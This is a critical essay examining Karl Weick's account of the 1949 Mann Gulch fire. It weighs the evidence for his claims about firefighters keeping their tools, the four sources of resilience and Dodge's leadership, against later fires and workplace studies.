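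The evidence from Mann Gulch supports the first group most. Dodge told the Board that he gave no reason for the order. "It wasn't necessary," he said, because the men could see the fire. Most of them were strangers to him. G. Stoney Alder, who compared the two fires, also emphasizes the leaders' weak authority and blames it partly on a lack of prior experience. In his view, the crews failed both to question authority and to obey it, so demanding more obedience would fix only half of the problem.

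Lack of practice is the easiest problem to correct. Instructors told smokejumpers early and repeatedly to carry out everything that was dropped to them, and nobody had them practice throwing equipment away while running. Fire shelters complicate the decision because a person cannot run and get under a shelter at the same time. Someone who can't decide may keep running with the tools, which postpones the choice. Keeping a tool can also make sense, since some tools can scrape the ground clear before a shelter is used.

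Weick illustrates the social problem by describing a line of people climbing an escape route. The second person sees that the first still has tools and concludes that the first is not scared. The third draws the same conclusion from the second. Everyone may be frightened while believing that the others are calm, and the last person, who feels the most heat, is out of the others' sight. At South Canyon the fire also kept running up side draws at right angles to the crew's route, which could have made people think they were beside the fire rather than in front of it.

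Weick was most interested in explanations based on what tools mean, which are the hardest to test. He cites Rhoades, who compared putting down a saw to running up a white flag, and another smokejumper, who said he became more afraid when he did the same. Both men did put their tools down, so their statements are evidence that letting go felt bad, but not that the feeling stopped anyone from doing it. The saw handle is evidence that someone held on, but not of why. Weick also describes sailors who refuse to take off steel-toed shoes on a sinking ship and pilots who are reluctant to eject. These comparisons make the idea plausible, but habit could explain those cases too.

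Weick suggested telling firefighters in advance that they will want to hang on to their equipment and that doing so could kill them. This is sensible advice whether they hang on out of pride, habit or confusion, so trainers do not have to settle which reason is right.

### Could lighter loads have saved the Mann Gulch crew?

In Rothermel's reconstruction, the crew covered the 1,350 feet between the turnaround and the order averaging 170 feet a minute, and arrived about a minute ahead of the fire. The table shows the estimated effect of going faster on that stretch. The last two columns are based on Rothermel's figures for the pause beside Dodge's fire and the final run, and on the assumption that the slowest men kept the time they gained.

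| Speed gain | Time for the stretch | Time saved | Lead on leaving Dodge | Distance before the fire catches them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 min 56 s | 0 s | 15 s | 100 yards |
| 10% | 7 min 13 s | 43 s | 58 s | 390 yards |
| 15% | 6 min 54 s | 62 s | 77 s | 510 yards |
| 20% | 6 min 37 s | 79 s | 94 s | 630 yards |

The savings are large compared with a one-minute lead. But Dodge gave the order at the end of this stretch, so nobody could have saved those seconds by obeying it. The estimate is instead relevant to whether he should have given the order eight minutes earlier, at the turnaround. When the Board asked why he had not lit an escape fire there, he said he had not thought it "absolutely necessary at that time to take preventive action".

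Keeping tools after the order could also have been dangerous. The crew covered the next 720 feet in two minutes. If tools and pack slowed a man from 360 to 300 feet a minute, carrying them all the way to Dodge's fire would have taken him 24 seconds longer, and the crew was only half a minute ahead of the main fire there. The 1996 article describes this situation, but at Mann Gulch the witnesses clearly put only Harrison in it.

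Extra time alone would not have been enough either. With a 10 percent gain, the slowest men would have got about 390 yards beyond Dodge, and the four men who did get 375 yards died there. Dodge had also seen fire at the head of the gulch, in the direction they were running. An extra minute would have helped men who climbed straight for the ridge more, or Dodge, who could have used it to explain his fire.

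These figures are rough. The 170 feet a minute includes the time the line took to turn around, and men in single file can go only as fast as the man in front of them. Putnam's percentages come from another slope and different equipment. Sallee also remembered the order coming after about 200 yards, not 450, and over that distance a 10 to 20 percent gain in speed saves only 19 to 35 seconds. Weight carried early in the retreat may have mattered, but the estimate can't show that anyone died because he refused to drop a tool.

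### The allegory about scholars

Weick wrote the 1996 article for the fortieth anniversary of ASQ, and it was mainly about his own profession. He thought organization scholars were facing rapid change while weighed down by familiar theories and methods, which they should learn to drop. He proposed four principles to guide their work: focus on relationships, use abstract concepts, connect those concepts to observations, and express the values that matter.

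Basbøll answered with Weick's own argument from 1993, that firefighters who throw away their tools lose their reason for being there. He argued that scholars likewise lose their reason for being believed when they throw away their standards of evidence, and he thought Weick had abandoned those standards in his handling of Maclean's book. The objection does not apply to every tool, since a scholar can give up a favorite theory and still check quotations. Dodge similarly ordered his men to drop only their heavy equipment.

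## Four sources of resilience and whether they could have helped

In the 1993 article, Weick also asked what might keep a group working after its formal structure fails. He proposed four sources of resilience: improvisation and bricolage, virtual role systems, the attitude of wisdom, and respectful interaction. He meant them to counter the loop in which lost roles and lost meaning make each other worse, but their usefulness doesn't depend on that loop, since a confused crew needs help whatever the cause.

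### Improvisation and bricolage

Bricolage means improvising a solution from whatever materials and knowledge are at hand. Weick's example is Dodge's escape fire, a solution available to the whole crew that only Dodge recognized. The invention surprised Weick because research on stress suggests that people under pressure fall back on their most practiced responses. James Fenimore Cooper had described a similar trick in his novel *The Prairie* (1827), but there is no evidence that Dodge knew the book, and he would not have learned the trick from his own experience, which was mostly in timber.

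Weick thought Dodge came up with the escape fire by recombining things he already knew. Firefighters learn that a fire needs oxygen, fuel and heat, and Dodge took away the fuel. The Forest Service also had four guidelines for emergencies, and Weick thought the escape fire fitted all of them "if we stretch a bit".

| Guideline | How Weick fits the escape fire to it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start a backfire if you can | It was an unconventional backfire | A backfire is meant to stop the main fire, and this one was not |
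| Get to the top of a ridge, where fuel is thinner | Dodge lit it near the top | He was about 200 yards below the top and thought the crew could not reach it |
| Turn into the fire and try to work through it | He burned a hole in the main fire | He lay still while the main fire passed |
| Don't let the fire pick the spot where it hits you | He chose the spot | None |

Only the last guideline fits easily. The second is a better description of what Rumsey did. According to Maclean's account of the retreat in *Young Men and Fire* (1992), Rumsey had noticed that fires wear out at the top of a ridge, and he kept thinking he would be safe if he could get there. He remembered thinking Dodge's fire was "a very good idea", but not what he thought it was good for. So Rumsey was also applying something he knew, and it saved his life. Weick counts his flight as a habit and Dodge's fire as creativity,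 but the guidelines can explain both.

Weick wanted the Forest Service to give improvisation more attention in a firefighter's job description, so that crew members would be readier to invent new roles and to accept them. He took a comparison from Stephen Pyne, a historian who had fought fires at the Grand Canyon. Park Service firefighters there could dispatch themselves to fires, while Forest Service crews relied on dispatchers, specialists and rules. The comparison shows that a looser style is possible, but Weick gives no accident figures to show that it is safer.

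The more serious problem is that other people may not understand an improvised solution. Maclean writes that no one in the Forest Service had ever seen or heard of a foreman getting ahead of his crew only to light a fire in front of them. Sallee told him, "We thought he must have gone nuts." Dodge's invention saved him, but to save the others, they had to recognize it in seconds, and training is a more reliable way to achieve that than creativity. Weick himself lists the escape fire among the tactics that firefighters learned after 1949, and a crew that has learned it doesn't need to improvise it.

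### Virtual role systems

In a virtual role system, each member keeps the whole group's roles in mind and can simulate them alone. People can hardly work out a shared account by talking in the chaos of a fire, so Weick suggested that each person do it in his own head. A man who loses sight of his foreman asks himself what the foreman would do, then does it or uses the answer to guide his own next step. Weick compares this to a hologram, in which each piece contains the whole image. He thought that if the men had been able to simulate Dodge, they might have found the escape fire less puzzling or invented something else that worked.

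But the men had little to build a simulation from, since most of them did not know Dodge. They also had little experience with large fires. According to Maclean, the Board's report listed the fires that Hellman, the second in command, had worked on in the two previous seasons: four of less than a quarter of an acre, two of up to nine acres, and three of 10 to 99 acres. Most jumpers had worked on fires so small that each man was nearly his own boss, so they had learned to make quick decisions for themselves but not to think like the foreman of a crew in a blowup.

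Knowing each other better would not have been enough either. Someone who knew the foreman's job perfectly would have expected Dodge to look for a route out, as foremen did. They would not have expected him to set fire to the grass, because Dodge himself had not planned it. A virtual role system can fill the gap when a leader disappears and the next step is routine, but it helps much less when the leader is present and doing something new.

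The idea is more useful for escape routes. Studying flight operations on aircraft carriers, Weick and Karlene Roberts found that people who avoided accidents lived by the rule "never get into anything without making sure you have a way out." Every crew member can apply that rule without knowing the foreman. Maclean reports that after Mann Gulch many smokejumper foremen adopted a similar practice, asking before each move where they could take the crew if the fire blew up and refusing to go if they did not like the answer.

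### The attitude of wisdom

Weick took his definition of wisdom from the psychologist John Meacham, who saw it as an attitude toward knowledge rather than a stock of facts. To be wise is "to know without excessive confidence or excessive cautiousness". Meacham argued that ignorance and knowledge grow together, because each thing a person learns raises new questions. Overconfident people stop asking questions because they think they know enough, and overcautious people stop because they fear the answers will make them less certain.

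Weick's example is a hunting ritual of the Naskapi, an Indigenous people of northern Quebec and Labrador. They held a caribou's shoulder bone over a fire until it cracked, then hunted in the direction of the cracks. Weick thought the ritual worked because past success did not affect the cracks. Hunters who return to wherever they last found game will use up the animals there, and the surviving animals will learn to avoid the hunters. But an experienced hunter read the cracks, so past experience had some influence. The reader had to use enough judgment to draw on what the hunters knew, but not so much that they went back to the same places.

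This cleverly explains why chance can help, but Weick offers no hunting records to show that it did. It also applies poorly to fire, because a random choice is valuable against an opponent that learns one's habits, which a fire does not do. Dodge needed a better estimate of where the fire would go next.

Basbøll replies, in his chapter of Armstrong and Lightfoot's *The Leading Journal in the Field* (2010), that Dodge already had the attitude Weick found missing. When Dodge turned away from the head of the fire, he made for the river partly because the crew could escape into the water if the wind changed and blew down the gulch. He therefore knew that he could not predict the wind and planned for the possibility that he was wrong about it.

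His plan failed because the spot fires started between the crew and the river. He had asked the right question and got an answer that stopped being true within half an hour, which is a strong objection to the idea that wisdom would have prevented the disaster. But Basbøll goes too far when he says the crew was wise as well. Dodge had doubts, but most of his men did not share them. In *South Canyon Revisited*, Weick points out that Dodge did not tell the men whether they were moving to escape a death trap, to attack the fire or simply to get closer to the river. Rothermel quotes Sallee's first impression that the fire "wasn't bad" and probably would not burn much more that night.

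Weick's definition is also weak because he doesn't specify how much doubt is right, so after an accident an analyst can always decide that the victims were too confident or too cautious. The 1995 talk comes closer to a claim researchers could check. Citing Pyne, Weick says that firefighters are most likely to have accidents in their first two years or after 10 to 15 years. He thinks beginners fail to recognize hazards, while veterans assume they have seen everything. The explanation for veterans is about wisdom, but the one for beginners is about missing knowledge, which fits Dodge's mostly first-year crew better.

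### Respectful interaction

The last source is a way of dealing with other people. Solomon Asch had run experiments in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give wrong answers, and many went along with the group. The psychologist Donald Campbell drew three rules from them, which Weick adopted:

- **Trust:** respect other people's reports and be willing to act on them.
- **Honesty:** report truthfully, so that others can rely on what you say.
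- **Self-respect:** respect your own perceptions, and try to fit them together with what others report.

Weick thought that when roles collapse, people who are used to dealing with each other in this way can still adapt to one another, copy someone's good idea without understanding it, or comply because they trust the person asking.

Weick used an air disaster to show what happens without these habits. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its takeoff without clearance and hit another 747 on the runway, killing 583 people. According to Weick, the KLM copilot had a strong hunch that the other plane was there but said nothing. The flight engineer did ask whether the other plane was clear of the runway, and the captain told him it was. His question fits another finding Weick cites. Linguists who studied this crash and the Air Florida flight 90 crash found that subordinates often softened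 their warnings into questions or hedged suggestions, and that captains were less likely to act on warnings phrased that way.

Weick suggests that a partner may matter more than an organization in a fire. His evidence from Mann Gulch is that Sallee and Rumsey stuck together and lived. The strongest support is Sallee's response when Rumsey collapsed in a juniper bush that would soon burn. Sallee stopped, looked at him coldly and stood there silently until he got up. Rumsey might well have died if he had been alone.

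The events before the ridge support the theory less well. Maclean says the two men were roommates and had been at the back of the line because they were carrying unsheathed saws. When Dodge turned the crew around, the two men were alarmed at once and hurried uphill to a place just behind him. Each therefore had a head start on most of the crew as well as a partner. Diettert, who had been working on a project with Rumsey before the fire, followed them to the rimrock and died, while Dodge survived without a partner. Nobody knows how many of the dead were also running with a friend. The partnership also did nothing for Harrison, since the two men passed him without stopping to help him up.

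The men could not have worked out what to do from Campbell's rules, either. Trust was a reason to follow Dodge into the burned grass, while self-respect was a reason to head for the ridge if that looked safer. Dodge, Sallee and Rumsey followed their own judgment and lived, but most of the others who followed theirs died.

### Did Dodge fail as a leader?

Weick ended the article by arguing, as he had not in his main analysis, that the disaster "can be understood as a dramatic failure of leadership". He took his standard of leadership from Robert Ginnett's research on airline captains. Check airmen, the pilots who evaluate other pilots, had identified some of these captains as excellent team leaders. The excellent captains did more to build a team when the crew first met. They covered the task, the crew's boundaries, the behavior they expected and the use of authority, and they spent the most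 time on whatever the airline had not defined. They counted flight attendants, gate staff and air traffic controllers as part of the crew. One told his crew that the airline assigned seats by seniority, not competence, and asked them to speak up about anything that would help. The excellent captains' briefings were no longer than other captains', but they talked less and listened more.

Weick said Dodge "did not build his team of smokejumpers in advance". In his later talk, Weick said a leader should give the crew the leader's view of what they face and what they should do, explain why, tell them what to watch for, and then ask them to talk. Some evidence supports his criticism of Dodge. According to Maclean, Dodge testified that after rejoining the men, he did not try to communicate with them until he ordered them to drop their heavy tools. By then he had already turned them around.

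Weick also qualified the charge, writing that the failures might be due to poor training, the limited understanding of leadership in the late 1940s, or a culture that emphasized individual work. He added that even the best leaders can suffer when structures begin to pull apart. These explanations all put at least part of the cause outside Dodge's control. Later writers were less careful. Basbøll notes that in 2006 Mary Ann Glynn and Heather Jamerson called the disaster "Dodge's failure".

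Basbøll rejects the charge altogether. In *Error and Blame, part 4* (2015), he writes that Dodge was a tragic figure whose men were unlucky, and that according to Maclean nothing could reasonably have been done. Basbøll relies mainly on Maclean's remark that if Socrates had been foreman, he and his crew would have burned to death while they sat considering the blowup. Maclean wrote that "dialogue doesn't work well when the temperature is approaching the lethal 140 degrees."

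This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Dodge should have held a discussion beside his escape fire, but it does not answer Weick's point about briefings, because Ginnett's captains gave theirs before takeoff. Maclean also did not think the disaster was unavoidable. In the same passage, he says one might have expected someone in the early smokejumper program to realize that a small fire would eventually blow up on a crew. He blames the organization's narrow purpose and training more than he blames Dodge.

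The way the Forest Service assembled crews also made Dodge's job harder. Basbøll, drawing on Maclean's book, reports that the Service could not afford to keep whole crews waiting in camp, so it sent men out individually to do menial jobs. When a fire started, it chose the men in camp who were highest on a list, and after the fire they went to the bottom. Maclean thought it was easy to see in this "the possibility of calamity in a crisis". The system worked on ordinary fires because, as Weick explains, each man cleared his own stretch of the line and did not need to know his neighbor well.

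Basbøll is right that Weick should have discussed the budget, since it explains why the men were strangers. But a briefing matters more when the crew are strangers. Airline crews often are too, and Ginnett's captains could quickly turn them into a team, although standard procedures and well-defined jobs helped. The fairest version of Weick's charge is that the service gave Dodge a crew he barely knew, and he missed a chance to explain himself to them. It is much less clear whether doing so would have saved anyone.

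### What was possible, and when

Most of what Weick recommends requires preparation. The table separates the opportunities by time.

| Time | What someone could have done | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | Teach escape fires and keep crews together | The program's focus on small fires, and its budget |
| 2:30 to 5:20 p.m. | Brief the crew and agree on how to handle surprises | A noisy, bumpy flight, then scattered cargo |
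| 5:20 to 5:45 | Explain the move and name a way out | Dodge was away until 5:40, and the way out was the river |
| 5:45 to 5:55 | Shout a reason for turning around or lighting the grass | Noise, smoke and a strung-out line |

A briefing before 5:20 could have included an instruction to obey the foreman, Dodge, even if he gave a strange order, and to ask about it later. It could not have included the escape fire, because he had not thought of it yet. The instruction might have led a few of the men close enough to hear him to join him in the burned area, but it would not have helped those out of earshot.

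The changes after 1949 were mostly of this preparatory kind. Maclean lists backup radios, harder physical training, and more instruction on large fires and on grass fires on steep slopes. Smokejumpers also became more like soldiers, and one who disregarded his foreman's orders on a fire would not jump again. Maclean wanted men smart enough to know that their lives sometimes depend on not asking questions. This conflicts with Weick's emphasis on doubt and improvisation, though it fits his hope that a crew would comply out of trust. Maclean credited the changes with nearly forty years without a smokejumper's death on the fire line. That record ended at South Canyon in 1994, and because the changes were made together, the record can't show which of them worked.

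Rothermel compares Mann Gulch with the Butte fire in Idaho, where a severe crown fire (one that burns through the treetops) trapped 73 firefighters on 29 August 1985. They sheltered for one to two hours in clearings that crews had prepared, each larger than a football field. All survived, and only five needed hospital treatment. Their leaders told them when to get under their fire shelters and moved them from hotter to cooler areas. They were badly frightened, but radio contact reassured them and nobody tried to run. A prison crew member pulled a bulldozer operator with no survival training from his machine and got him into a shelter.

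The crews at Butte had much of what Weick thought Dodge's men lacked, but they also had clearings and shelters. Investigators estimated that without these at least 60 of the 73 would have died, which suggests that discipline alone would have saved few of them. Discipline may still have been necessary, since a clearing protects only people who stay in it. To separate the effect of discipline from that of the clearings and shelters, a researcher would need to compare crews with the same equipment but different leadership in similar fires. The Butte crews also belonged to a large organization that had been on the fire for some time, while Dodge's crew was making the first attack.

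The Thirtymile fire in Washington State in 2001 is a partial counterpart, because the trapped crew had shelters but poor cohesion. An investigator writing for the US Forest Service described it as largely "two crews of strangers" from two districts that had not trained or worked together. The four firefighters who died had deployed their shelters on a rocky slope, while those who deployed on the road below survived, so position, rather than poor cohesion, may again explain the deaths.

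### Tests in other workplaces

Fire agencies have widely adopted Weick's ideas. Jason Good, one of his last doctoral students, told Butcher that the ideas became "part of the intellectual infrastructure of modern wildland fire management", and cited training materials and Forest Service publications. This shows that managers found the ideas useful, but not that crews who learned them were safer.

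Researchers have tried to measure some of the four sources with questionnaires. Mallak and Yildiz (2016) used answers from 540 hospital executives and nurses to build a 20-item scale inspired by Weick's theory. One of its four parts measures bricolage. Another, "team efficacy", resembles a virtual role system. It covers whether people understand their colleagues' roles and can cope when someone is absent.

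Mallak and Shank (2021), in *Workplace Resilience and Performance*, gave the scale to 357 full-time workers in the United States and asked how often they had too much work or ran into obstacles such as bad equipment and interruptions. Team efficacy was not significantly related to either (p = 0.89 for workload and 0.19 for obstacles). People who scored higher on bricolage reported more obstacles, perhaps because obstacles force people to improvise. The team efficacy result is weak evidence against virtual role systems because Mallak and Shank surveyed individuals about teams, did not measure performance, and used a statistical model that fitted the data poorly (its comparative fit index was 0.79, and researchers usually want at least 0.90).

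Medical research comes closer to Weick's claims about leadership and speaking up. *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU* (2026) studied intensive care for newborns, with 115 responses, judging by its regressions. Where leaders did more to encourage teamwork, staff felt safer taking interpersonal risks and said they spoke up more, but leaders' behavior explained only about 4 percent of the variation in each. It did not significantly predict how well staff thought the team worked together (p = 0.19). Neither of the two positive results (p = 0.029 and p = 0.045) would pass a strict correction for testing three outcomes.

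*Debriefing in practice* (2026), a survey-based study of paramedic training, also links feeling safe with speaking up. People found it easier to raise problems with patient safety than conflicts within the team. Because the researchers measured everything at one time, they cannot tell whether feeling safe led people to speak up or people felt safe because they had spoken up before without getting into trouble.
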